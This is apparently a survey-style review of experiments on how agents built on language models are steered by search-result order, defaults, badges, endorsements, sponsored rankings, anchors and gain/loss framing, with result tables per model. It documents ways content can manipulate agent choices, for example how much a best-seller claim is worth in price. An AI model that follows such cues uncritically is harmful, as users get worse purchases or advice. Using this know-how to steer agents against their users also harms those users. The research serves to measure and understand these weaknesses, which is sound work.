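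### Swapping two documents

The most detailed study of these stages is Xiao and Yu's *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, published in November 2026. They generated small collections of fictional documents, which they call worlds, so that no model could answer from memory and every document's role was known in advance. Each of the 200 worlds in the main experiment on order held three documents that supported the right answer, two that supported a particular wrong answer, and others that were irrelevant to the question. The documents were typically 17 or 18 words long.

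For one question, the agent had to find who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Its first search returned three results. One snippet pointed to Maren Morrow, the wrong answer, another pointed to Ines Ashdown, the right one, and the third was irrelevant. Each model went through each world twice, once with the wrong document first and the right one second, and once with the two swapped. It had three tool calls, enough to search once and read two documents.

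Xiao and Yu use "anchoring" to mean the influence of the first document, which is a position effect. They measured it as the rise in the share of runs that ended with the wrong answer when the wrong document came first. They then repeated the comparison without tools, putting the full text of all five relevant documents in the prompt.

| Model | Rise when the agent searched (points) | Rise with all evidence supplied (points) | Declined to choose when searching (%) |
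|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 27 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89 |

When the agents ran their own searches, the effect was statistically clear for nine of the ten models and ranged from 7.6 to 66 points. The exception was Claude Fable 5, which returned so many empty responses that the true effect could be positive or negative.

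The differences between models are hard to interpret without the last column. The effect is smallest for GLM-5, but GLM-5 declined to choose in 89 percent of its runs, which is usually a sensible response to two sources that contradict each other. When it did choose, its answer depended almost entirely on which document came first. Xiao and Yu's counts imply that it answered wrongly in about 15 of 17 cases with the wrong document first, and in at most one of 27 with the right document first.

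### When all the evidence is in the prompt

When all five documents were supplied, only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable effect of order. This doesn't establish that order matters only because agents have to search, since supplying the documents changed other things too. An agent that read all five documents saw three supporting the right answer and two supporting the wrong one. The first page of search results showed one of each, and three tool calls were too few to open the rest. The supplied documents were complete, while the search snippets were nine words long. Xiao and Yu also shuffled the remaining documents separately for each order, so more than the first position changed, and they took these results from earlier runs. They treat the comparison as a reference point for this reason.

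Presentation may also influence an agent's answers even when it has almost no effect on how often they are wrong. With everything supplied, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the right answer in 141 of 200 runs when a right document came first and in 125 when a wrong one did. Most of the difference came from runs in which it declined to choose, which the main measure does not count as wrong.

Position can also affect which real web pages an agent cites. In *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026), GPT-5.4 answered everyday questions with a search tool that returned up to 10,000 characters of text from each of five pages, so it did not need to open any of them. It cited 85 percent of the documents that ranked first when they first appeared and 43 percent of those that ranked fifth. However, search engines put better pages first, so this gap is weak evidence that position matters. When Selvam and Ghosh replayed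 the same searches and only swapped two documents that supported the same fact, the higher place raised a document's chance of being cited by 7.9 percentage points. In a separate set of questions, it did not raise that chance.

Aspects of presentation other than position also affected GPT-5.4's citations, even when it had all the text. Selvam and Ghosh produced two versions of a document with the same facts, one in continuous prose and one with headings and lists. GPT-5.4 cited the prose version an average of 2.7 times per answer and the structured version about half a citation more, while the competing document's citations hardly changed. The two versions also differed somewhat in wording, so layout may not explain the whole increase.

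### Not opening and not correcting

In Xiao and Yu's experiment, the records of what each agent opened show that some wrong answers came from agents that never opened the document that would have corrected them, and others came from agents that did open it.

When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 opened a document supporting the right answer in only 58 of 200 runs. It never gave the wrong answer in those runs, but it did in 43 percent of the other 142. A check of the grading showed that in a few of these cases Opus 5 had only mentioned the wrong name, and removing them lowers the rate to 37 percent.

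The limit on tool calls may have caused much of Opus 5's position effect. In an earlier version of the experiment, agents could exceed the limit by sending several calls at once, and the effect was 7 points. When Xiao and Yu enforced the limit on every call, the effect rose to 36 points, while no other model's effect changed by more than 8.

MiniMax M2.5 opened a correcting document in 181 of 200 runs, but still gave the wrong answer in 66 percent of those 181. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the wrong answer in 69 percent of the 193 runs in which it opened one. Making these agents read more might not help them answer correctly.

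This split is only descriptive, because the agents chose whether to read the correcting document. Snippets also revealed part of the answer, so an agent that didn't open a document may still have seen the name in it. Even agents that read both documents had little basis for telling which one was the correction. When Xiao and Yu showed Claude Haiku 4.5 pairs of opposing texts without the question, it could tell which side a text belonged to only 59 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. With one document on each side, an agent had good reason to report a conflict or search again. A search ranking may indicate relevance, but it gives little reason to believe the first of two contradictory claims.

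### Dead ends and wrong guesses

What an agent reads also depends on what is already in its context when it writes its next query. Xiao and Yu tested this with questions that took four documents to answer. They began some runs with a record of ten searches along an unproductive path, and others with ten searches of the same length and format that were unrelated to both the productive and unproductive paths. They then checked whether any later search returned mostly documents from the productive path.

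With the neutral record, every model except Qwen3-Next always found the productive path, and Qwen3-Next found it in 87 percent of runs. The dead-end record cut Qwen3-Next's rate to 23.5 percent and lowered the rates of seven other models by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points. MiniMax M2.5 was unaffected. People's reluctance to abandon past work is often explained by their feeling responsible for it, but describing the searches as another assistant's work made no detectable difference to the models. The old results seem to have steered the new queries regardless of who had supposedly run the earlier searches.

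In the third experiment, the user added a wrong guess to the question and asked the agent to check it. Accuracy fell by 15 to 44 points for six of nine models and did not detectably change for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. The six models went wrong at different stages:

- GPT-5.6 Luna's searches returned evidence against the guess in 20.5 percent of runs, down from 76 percent without the guess. It had started putting the guessed name in its queries, and a keyword search then returned documents containing that name. GPT-5.6 Sol did much the same.
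- Qwen3-Next still found opposing evidence in most runs but opened it far less often.
- Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 opened opposing evidence almost as often as before, yet their accuracy fell by 15 to 22 points.

Finding the right document can be hard even without a misleading guess. In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna had to identify one scientific paper per question from a description. Keyword searches returned the paper among the top 20 results for 336 of 540 questions, so the agent had little chance to open it for the other 204.

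Xiao and Yu then added an instruction to look for evidence against the leading answer. The share of runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol opened such evidence rose by about 40 points, and so did its accuracy. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30 points, although it opened opposing evidence hardly more often. MiniMax M2.5 opened it in 7 percent more of its runs and became 10.5 points less accurate. Opening more opposing evidence therefore does not necessarily make an agent more accurate. These tests were exploratory, but the pattern makes sense if the instruction helps Sol find documents it would otherwise have missed, while MiniMax mishandles documents it has already read.

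### Shopping with more room to search

Three tool calls is a tight limit, and shopping agents can often make more. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions run with five language models, at different levels of reasoning effort, with field data on human shoppers. The agents searched more widely than people did. Like people, they were less likely to inspect listings further down, but the drop was smaller. This agrees with the music experiment of Hashemi and colleagues, in which people favoured early titles more than most models did.

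Unlike people, the agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of the list. Wadi and Ma compare this to the "lost in the middle" effect, an earlier finding that language models use information in the middle of a long text less well than information at either end. For a seller, being listed last could be better than being listed in the middle.

Once the agents had inspected the listings, position affected their choices mainly at lower reasoning effort. Higher effort also reduced the penalty for middle listings in every model that had one. Wadi and Ma conclude that a product's displayed attributes may matter more than its placement when an agent does the searching. Their results are more reassuring than Xiao and Yu's, probably in part because the tasks differed. A shopping agent can compare prices and ratings, whereas Xiao and Yu's agents had two short documents that contradicted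 each other.

Tests in the shop that Li, Epperson and colleagues built partly support the finding about reasoning effort. With about 70 products per task and eight kinds of steering switched on, including sponsored slots and biased rankings, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 52 percent of runs at low effort and 90 percent at high effort. In a catalogue of 2,112 products spread over 88 pages, the high-effort agent still bought the best product in 90 percent of runs without steering, although that product was never on the first page of the default order. With steering, it did not buy the best product in any of 50 runs. Each time, it stopped on the first page and bought something that met the user's basic requirements. More reasoning may help an agent compare the options it has read about, but here it did not make the agent look past a first page filled with products the shop was promoting.

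## How strongly do defaults, badges and endorsements pull?

A default or a label can change an agent's choice even after the agent has read about its options. In ACES, the "Overall Pick" badge more than doubled a product's odds of being chosen with all three models. Other experiments have compared agents with people, varied how much the agents reason, and expressed a label's effect in money.

### The hidden-basket game

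In May 2025, Cherep and colleagues ran the first systematic test of nudges on agents. They used a game that Frederick Callaway and colleagues had designed for people, the same one in which a default basket raised the scores of both people and models. The game shows a table with a row for each prize and a column for each basket. Each cell hides the number of that prize in that basket, from 0 to 10. The agent calls one tool to uncover a cell and another to pick a basket. Suppose prize A is worth 19 points and prize B is worth 11. A basket with 8 of A and 3 of B is worth 8 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 185 points. A player who uncovers four cells at 2 points each before choosing it scores 185 − 8 = 177.

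The researchers tried four changes to the game:

- **Default.** The agent can accept the default basket at once or decline it and play on.
- **Suggestion.** A message points to one basket and reveals its largest quantity for free, for example "Consider basket 6 - it has 8 A prizes!" It appears either at the start or after the agent has made a choice.
- **Highlighting.** In one row, picked at random, uncovering a cell costs 1 point instead of 3.
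- **Optimal nudge.** Six cells are open from the start. Three are random, and a mathematical model of how people search picks the other three to raise the player's expected score.

People took the default basket in 88 percent of games that offered one. In games without a default, they ended up with the basket that would have been the default 51 percent of the time. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku took the default every time it was offered. All four averaged exactly 179.54 points, presumably because each collected whatever the default basket held. Always taking the default scored well in this game, but it hid large differences in skill. Without the default, GPT-4o Mini did worse than random choice.

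People accepted the default less often than these models did, but they were no more selective, accepting it about as often when it was the best basket as when it was not.

Suggestions were a harder test because the suggested basket was random, so the only useful information in the message was the one quantity it revealed. People took an early suggestion 37 percent of the time, while the eight models took it between 62 percent (Gemini 1.5 Flash) and 99 percent (Claude 3 Haiku) of the time. People scored about 171 points with or without the suggestion. GPT-4o also scored 171 without it, but no model scored above 159 with an early one. GPT-4o had earned more by accepting good defaults, but accepting random suggestions lowered its earnings.

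Highlighting had mixed effects. When the highlighted, discounted row held the most valuable prize, people opened a cell there first 94 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent when it did not. In the second case, GPT-4o still started there 83 percent of the time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro always did. Starting there was partly reasonable because the discount was real, and GPT-4o's average score rose from 163 to 172 with highlighting.

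The optimal nudge tested whether a model can use better information rather than whether it follows advice. Opening the chosen cells instead of six random ones raised people's average score from 163 to about 175 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 157 to 176. GPT-4o Mini stayed between 130 and 138 whichever cells were open.

### Newer models in the same game

*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) extended the experiment to fourteen models. At their providers' standard reasoning settings, GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed defaults and suggestions at rates the researchers could not distinguish from people's.

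Much of the improvement seems to come from reasoning. With minimal reasoning effort, GPT-5 took the default 99 percent of the time, like the older models. With medium effort, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all took it less often than people did. GPT-5 accepted 64 percent of early suggestions at minimal effort and 60 percent at low effort, compared with 35 percent for people in this analysis, and its rate fell further as effort rose. The extra reasoning makes each decision more expensive, and taking the default less often than people did may not have been an improvement, given how well the default paid.

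Two simpler remedies were asking a model to think step by step and showing it games that people had played. Either one brought some models' search patterns closer to people's but left most models too responsive to the nudges.

### Two products in a shop

The basket game has no brands or customer reviews. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied cues in an online shop in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*. They built ABxLab, software that edits a web page before the agent reads it, and ran more than 80,000 shopping trials with 17 models. In each trial, the agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put the better product in the cart. The two products were in the same category, their customer ratings differed by at most 10 points out of 100, and their prices differed by at most 50 percent.

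The software could insert one of ten messages under one product's title. Some were endorsements, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a claim that Wirecutter, a product review site, had made it a top pick. Others were about scarcity, free shipping or a two-for-one offer, and two were warnings, such as one that a newer version existed. Thirty people also made 50 choices each among the same pairs.

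The table gives the estimated change in the chance of choosing a product, in percentage points, for eight of the models and for people. The last column comes from trials in which the two products had the same rating and price.

| Chooser | Higher rated | Cheaper | Viewed first | With message | With message, rating and price equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 16.7 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
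| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 13.4 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.2 | 32.4 | 7.7 | 30.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 31.9 | −10.0 | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | −9.2 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | −2.0 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 88.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 4.0 | 9.9 | not tested |

The first two columns are weak evidence for Cherep, Ma and colleagues' claim that the agents are strongly biased choosers, because most shoppers would want an agent to prefer a higher rating or a lower price. The stronger objection is that small differences in rating or price were enough to settle a choice, and much larger ones had little additional effect.

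Averaged over the four effects, every model was more susceptible than people, with at least 13 points against about 7. The researchers also write that agents were more susceptible on every dimension, but nine of the 17 models had a smaller message effect than the human 9.9 points on the pairs that people also saw. The human figures are uncertain, since they rest on 1,500 choices and only the message effect was statistically significant.

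The effects in the last column are much larger because the messages worked mainly as tie-breakers. For o3, the effect was 7.7 points on the original pairs, 18.7 on pairs with equal ratings, and 48.4 when prices were equal too. The model seems to have compared ratings first, then prices, and used the message when neither settled the choice. A shopper who knows nothing else about two similar kettles might sensibly use an honest best-seller label the same way. Nobody has tested people on these equalised pairs, so it is unclear whether the messages would sway them less than they swayed o3.

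The average over ten messages also mixes nudges with messages that give the buyer a practical reason to choose differently. The Wirecutter endorsement had the largest effect and the two-for-one offer the second largest. The two-for-one offer is an incentive, not a nudge, because it halves the price per item. A warning that the buyer can't return a product is also useful information.

A user's stated opinion of a cue can override the cue. The researchers tested this on six of the models by adding a sentence about the user's tastes to the task. The effect of expert endorsements almost vanished when the sentence said that the user did not trust expert recommendations. When it said that the user valued them highly, the agents chose the endorsed product nearly every time and largely stopped weighing price and rating. Similarly, the price-sensitive prompt in ACES sharply reduced the value of the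 top row. Such instructions carry a risk, because an agent may treat a mild preference as an absolute rule.

### More reasoning, two opposite effects

In a grocery experiment from September 2026, Halimeh and colleagues ran 3,600 agents, half with reasoning switched off and half with it set to high. Each agent bought one item in each of six categories, choosing between two products each time. A third of the agents saw a neutral shop, a third found one product in each category already selected, and a third saw one product presented as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category.

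Half of the nudged agents had one set of products as the target and half had the other set. Any real advantage of a product therefore cancels out, and without a nudge agents should pick the target 50 percent of the time. They did. The nudges moved the estimated rate a long way from there:

| Condition | No reasoning (%) | High reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral shop | 50 | about 50 |
| Product already selected | 92 | 86 |
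| Highest customer satisfaction | 96 | 98 |

Halimeh and colleagues explain these opposite effects with dual-process theory, which divides human thinking into fast, automatic judgement and slow deliberation. A default works when the chooser does nothing, so an agent that compares the two products is more likely to find a reason to switch. A claim about customer satisfaction works only if the chooser considers it, and more reasoning gives it more weight. They add that training on human feedback may make models inclined to agree with other people's opinions.

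A simpler reading, which needs no theory of two systems, is that a preselected box is poor evidence about the quality of milk, while high customer satisfaction is fairly good evidence. With similar products and no stated preference from the user, an agent that thinks longer should then discount the box and keep the satisfaction claim. The experimenters had assigned the claim arbitrarily, but the agents had no way to know that. The basket game fits this reading, since GPT-5 could check a suggestion by uncovering more cells, and more reasoning made it less willing to follow suggestions.

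The pooled figures also don't show how much the models differed. High reasoning cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of the default from 84 to 48 percent, which is chance level, and GPT-5.4's from 84 to 73. It made almost no difference to GPT-5.4-mini or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Reasoning strengthened the effect of the satisfaction claim mainly in two small models, from 91 to 99 percent with GPT-5.4-mini and from 97 to nearly 100 with Claude Haiku 4.5. No single model clearly showed both a weaker effect of the default and a stronger effect of the satisfaction claim. With GPT-5.4, reasoning slightly weakened the satisfaction claim as well, though the rate was about 99 percent either way.

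These comparisons are harder when a model already chooses the promoted product almost every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the product with the satisfaction claim in every trial at both settings, so reasoning had no room to increase the effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the default in all or nearly all trials. When rates are this high, the estimated size of the effect depends partly on the statistical model's assumptions. Halimeh and colleagues suggest that the satisfaction claim's effect may have grown mostly in small models because the large ones almost always followed it already. They had not predicted this difference between small and large models and treat it as exploratory.

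### Putting a price on a cue

A choice rate cannot rise above 100 percent however strong the cue is. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, get around this limit by making the cue compete with money. They show a model two products with the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications, and add one sentence to the description of one of them. They then raise that product's price in steps until the model chooses it only half the time. The premium at that point is the cue's price-equivalent:

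```
S(g) = share of trials in which the model chooses the product
       with the cue when that product costs g percent more
PE   = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ 1/2
```

S(g) is an average over several product pairs and four layouts. Each product carries the cue in half of the trials, and the product with the cue comes first in half of them. This counterbalancing prevents a preference for the first option, or for one of the products, from being mistaken for an effect of the cue. The test measures S(g) at eight premiums between 0 and 26 percent, then interpolates linearly between the two premiums where S(g) falls on either side of one half. If a model chose the product with the cue 56 percent of the time at a 12 percent premium and 44 percent of the time at an 18 percent premium, its price-equivalent would be 15 percent.

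GPT-4o's price-equivalent for the sentence "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" was 12.9 percent, or about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. On average, GPT-4o would recommend a $145 pair with this sentence more often than a $130 pair without it that had the same specifications and rating. If the pair with the sentence cost $150, GPT-4o would usually recommend the cheaper pair.

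### Why equal choice rates can hide unequal cues

Two cues can produce similar choice rates at equal prices even when one pulls twice as hard as the other. Suppose that a language model chooses the cued option with probability S(g) = F(δ − λg), where g is the option's price premium in percent, δ is the pull of the cue, λ is the model's sensitivity to price, and F is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The price-equivalent, PE = δ/λ, is the premium at which the higher price cancels the pull of the cue. At equal prices, the model chooses the cued option 95.3 percent of the time if δ is 3 and 99.8 percent of the time if δ is 6. If λ is 0.3 for each percentage point of price, the price-equivalents are 10 and 20 percent.

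GPT-4o's results for headphones follow this pattern. Each of these six conditions won at least 95 percent of trials at equal prices:

| Sentence added to one product | Price-equivalent (%) |
|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6 |
| "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing." | 2.0 |
| Best-seller with 10,000 customers, against a neutral sentence of similar length | 10.6 |
| Best-seller with 10,000 customers | 12.9 |
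| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8 |
| Number one best-seller with 100,000 customers | 21.4 |

At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the headphones with the serial-number sentence 99 percent of the time, but a premium of about $2.60 on a $130 pair cancelled that preference. The expert recommendation could offset a premium of about $26. An audit that recorded only choices at equal prices would have rated the two as similarly strong.

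The simple model is only an approximation, because λ changed with the cue. Each extra percentage point of price lowered the log-odds of choosing a product by about 1.1 with no cue and by about 0.3 with the 10,000-customer claim. A strong cue may therefore also make the agent less responsive to price.

### Information or wording?

A high price-equivalent isn't necessarily a mistake, because a claim that 10,000 customers chose a product could be useful information. But the model might still be overpaying for that information, since both products in a pair already showed the same rating from the same number of customers, and a shopper may not think the extra popularity is worth $17.

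The effect of these claims on GPT-4o depended on their content, not just on whether they sounded authoritative. "A popular choice" had an effect of 0.7 percent and "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" 1.3 percent, far less than the claims with larger numbers and the word "best-selling". On a coffee machine, "Recommended by audio experts" had an effect of 1.9 percent, compared with 21.6 percent for "Recommended by coffee experts".

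Rewording a fact without changing it is a cleaner test, since any premium must come from the wording. Buecheler and colleagues found a price-equivalent of zero when they described one product with "25% of shoppers" and the other with "1 in 4 shoppers", and also when they rated one 4.8 out of 5 and the other 9.6 out of 10. GPT-4o passed both tests but failed badly when one wording stressed buyers who kept a product and the other stressed buyers who returned it. Twelve truthful rewrites of one full product description, all with the same facts and cues, had price-equivalents from 2.3 to 8.0 percent.

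### Comparing models

The full set of cues was tested only on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and Jev, a TypeSafe AI system that returns a probability for each option instead of text. Other models received a shorter set. The table's second column gives the share of trials in which a model chose a product over an identical one that was 10 percent cheaper to buy. The remaining columns give price-equivalents for headphones, in percent.

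| Model | Chose the dearer product (%) | Best-seller, 10,000 customers | Expert recommendation | Few left in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 12.9 | 19.8 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0 or less |
| Claude Haiku | 18 | 9.8 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 0.0 |
| Nova Micro | 44 | over 110 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Jev | 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

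These price-equivalents are a poor way to rank models. Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, kept choosing the best-seller at more than twice the price, but it barely responded to price even when no cue was present. Dividing a cue's ordinary effect by such a small price sensitivity gives an enormous price-equivalent. A comparison between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet is fairer because both nearly always rejected the more expensive of two identical products. Scarcity cues had a weak effect on every model, and Claude Sonnet chose the product with few left in only 19 percent of trials at equal prices. Similarly, the scarcity notice in ACES never helped a product.

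These percentages are rough estimates. Each category had only six product pairs, and GPT-4o's price-equivalent for the 10,000-customer claim ranged from 10 percent on one pair to more than 26 percent on another. Claude Sonnet's pooled figure for that claim is 1.8 percent, but the median of its six pairs is 10 percent. Rephrasing the request shifted the figures for the strongest cues by up to about 8 points. The four popularity claims kept the same order under every rephrasing with GPT-4o, so the ranking of cues is more reliable than the exact percentages.

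The input format also mattered. When Jev received the two products as a structured object instead of running text, the price-equivalent of the 10,000-customer claim rose from 2.0 to 10.8 percent. The endorsement in ACES also had a stronger effect in JSON than on a page.

### What the first place is worth

The same method can measure the value of an option's place in the list, which the platform controls and the seller usually does not. Buecheler and colleagues showed each model two identical products without any cue and raised the price of the one listed first. Being listed first was worth 1.0 percent of the price with GPT-4o, 1.2 percent with Claude Sonnet, 1.9 percent with Claude Haiku and 3.2 percent with Llama-3.3-70B. It was worth 14 percent with GPT-4o mini and at least 80 percent with Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B. On a $130 product, that is $1.30 for GPT-4o and about $18 for GPT-4o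 mini.

A product's position and the cues attached to it also reinforce each other. The expert recommendation had an effect of 25.7 percent on GPT-4o's choices when the recommended product came first and 13.1 percent when it came second.

Most of these values are much smaller than those from ACES, where moving a product to the top row could offset roughly a doubling of its price for two of the three models. The models differ, but the choice in ACES was also harder. With two identical products, a model only has to compare prices. The eight products in ACES differed in brand, rating, reviews and price, so position could matter more. The use of screenshots in ACES may also have contributed. When Buecheler and colleagues showed their two products as an image, the preference for one position became so strong that they could not measure the price of a visual cue.

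The direction of the order effect depends on the set-up. GPT-4o favoured the first option when both descriptions were in one prompt. In ABxLab, where it read two product pages in separate tabs, it was 39.5 percentage points less likely to choose the product it had viewed first when ratings and prices were equal.

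## Do anchors and framing in returned data shift an agent's judgement?

Badges and list positions make an agent favour one option. Anchors and frames can also change how it judges a single option, such as whether 212 euros is a good fare or whether a refund of 80 percent is generous. Researchers have often measured anchoring and framing in language models, but mostly with questions in plain prompts. The clearest evidence from agents that use a browser comes from misleading charts.

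### Measuring the pull of an anchor

The usual design follows Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune. Some trials mention a low number before the question and others a high one, and the shift is the difference between the average estimates. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, used this design on six small open models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. One prompt repeated the original question about African countries in the United Nations, with the same two numbers. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability p(i) that the model gave to each answer from 0 to 100 percent, and from these an expected estimate:

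```
E = 0·p(0) + 1·p(1) + ... + 100·p(100)
shift = E(high anchor) − E(low anchor)
```

The high anchor usually raised the expected estimate, by amounts that varied a lot between models.

A raw shift is hard to compare across questions, because it depends on the units and on how far apart the anchors are. The anchoring index corrects for this by dividing the shift by the distance between the anchors. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used a version with natural logarithms, so that a 10 percent shift counts the same for a small quantity as for a large one:

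```
AI = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)]
     / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]
```

An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. Jhang set the high anchor at 1.5 times the true value and the low anchor at the true value divided by 1.5. For an invented bridge 600 metres long, the anchors would be 900 and 400. If a model guessed 660 metres after the high anchor and 540 after the low one, the index would be ln(660/540) / ln(900/400) = 0.201 / 0.811, or about 0.25.

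### Anchoring results by model

Jhang's November 2026 experiment used plain prompts and barred the models from using tools. When the prompt said that an unrelated random number generator had produced the anchor, Qwen3-8B's average index was about 0.95, meaning its estimates after the high anchor were typically more than twice those after the low one. The index was 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b, a difference of about 3 percent, and was also small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one lowered Qwen3-8B's index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's to 0.20.

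The small values should be interpreted cautiously because the questions were about checkable facts. Jhang dropped the formal anchoring tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash after screening for questions the models could already answer. A model that can recall the length of a bridge has no reason to adjust its answer toward a random number, or even toward a wrong number from a source that the prompt describes as reliable.

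Uncertainty seems to make anchors stronger. Owusu and Feldman (2026) tested versions of Llama and Qwen and found that the less confident a model was, the more an anchor moved it. Accuracy made no difference, since confidently wrong models resisted anchors as well as accurate ones did. Tests on well-known facts may therefore understate how much an anchor matters when an agent judges something its training could not settle, such as whether this morning's fare is good. The study also found that high anchors moved the models more than low ones.

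*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, October 2026) tested judgement calls instead of facts. Seven models read short management scenarios, with and without an anchor, and picked an answer on a numbered scale. All seven moved towards the anchor. Their average shifts ranged from 11% of the scale's length (Qwen3 with reasoning) to 20% (Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning), with a mean of 16%, or 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale. This study also used plain prompts rather than tool outputs, and it included only five anchoring scenarios.

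More reasoning did not reduce anchoring in this experiment, though the test was narrow. Kraishan logged how many tokens (word fragments) each model used for reasoning and found that raising the limit often made little difference. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting that allowed reasoning. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 went from none to several hundred, and its biases stayed about the same size. However, *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that reasoning gave some protection. The results may differ because the tasks did. Reasoning can help a model recall or work out a fact, but an open judgement gives it less information to work with.

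Research such as *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies the circuits inside models that carry an anchor's influence, so it addresses what causes the effect rather than how large it is.

### List prices, earlier scores and first bids

The anchors an agent is most likely to encounter are former prices, earlier estimates and opening offers. The closest test is in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which simulated price negotiations between language models and told the sellers to use anchoring. The models were susceptible to it, as people are. However, a seller's opening offer is evidence of what the seller hopes to get, so part of the response may be reasonable. An agent might also be more suspicious of an opponent's offer than of a field in a database.

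Valencia-Clavijo cites work by Stureborg and colleagues in which a model's previous ratings influenced its later ones. An agent that revises a document and asks a scoring tool for a new mark would face the same problem if the old mark were still in the text.

None of these experiments put an anchor in a tool's output, so they don't show how the field `"was_eur": 289` would affect the choice between flights B and C. The effect may be weaker than in the laboratory, because the tool returns the actual fare and the agent can compare B's 212 euros with C's 189 euros instead of guessing. However, a former price looks relevant to the choice, unlike a number from a spun wheel, which could strengthen the effect.

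A cue's effect can also depend on what the model knows about its origin. In another part of Jhang's experiment, models judged which of two options would be better for a character in a story. When the prompt said that one option was a default someone had set at random, Jhang found no confirmed effect on the answers. Advice from an independent person who had studied the character's circumstances clearly affected every model's answers. This supports the idea that agents follow defaults in a shop partly because they interpret them as advice.

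### Gains and losses in high-stakes advice

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest recent test of how framing affects advice. It uses 240 scenarios about health, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights, in which somebody is considering an action with an uncertain result. Each scenario came with four probabilities of success (20, 40, 60 and 80 percent) and three wordings, which makes 2,880 prompts. The gain wording gave the chance of success, for instance 80 percent, and the loss wording gave the corresponding 20 percent chance of not succeeding. The third wording was neutral and served for secondary comparisons.

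Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to a proposed action. The answer differed between the gain and loss wordings in 32.4 percent of 6,644 matched sets, but only 0.63 percent switched between "yes" and "no". The most common change, in 1,301 sets, was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording. In another 681 sets, the answer went from "yes" to "uncertain".

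GPT-4o-mini changed its answer most often, in 63 percent of sets. The rate was 33 percent for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29 percent for GPT-4.1-mini, 23 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 22 percent for Qwen3-VL-235B.

Random variation explains only a small part of this. In a follow-up with three of the models, Zhang and colleagues ran each prompt three times. Two runs disagreed 7 percent of the time when their wording was the same and 34 percent of the time when it was opposite. When the prompt stated both probabilities, the rate of changed answers fell to about 7 percent, so the models evidently could treat the two descriptions alike when given both.

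The changes matter even though few were outright reversals, because an agent that is uncertain might ask its user or look for more information, while one that has settled on "no" would drop the option. The loss wording also raised the models' risk scores for the proposed action. On a scale from 1 to 5, the increase was 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20 percent, but only 0.11 when it was 80 percent.

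### Reading more before choosing

An agent can usually look for more information before it decides, which might weaken the effect of the first description it reads. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested this in November with four scenarios modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. In each, 600 people, $600,000, 600 pieces of equipment or 600 hectares of forest were at risk. The safe option saved a third for certain, and the risky option saved either everything or nothing. Each scenario had one version that described the outcomes as gains and another that described them as losses.

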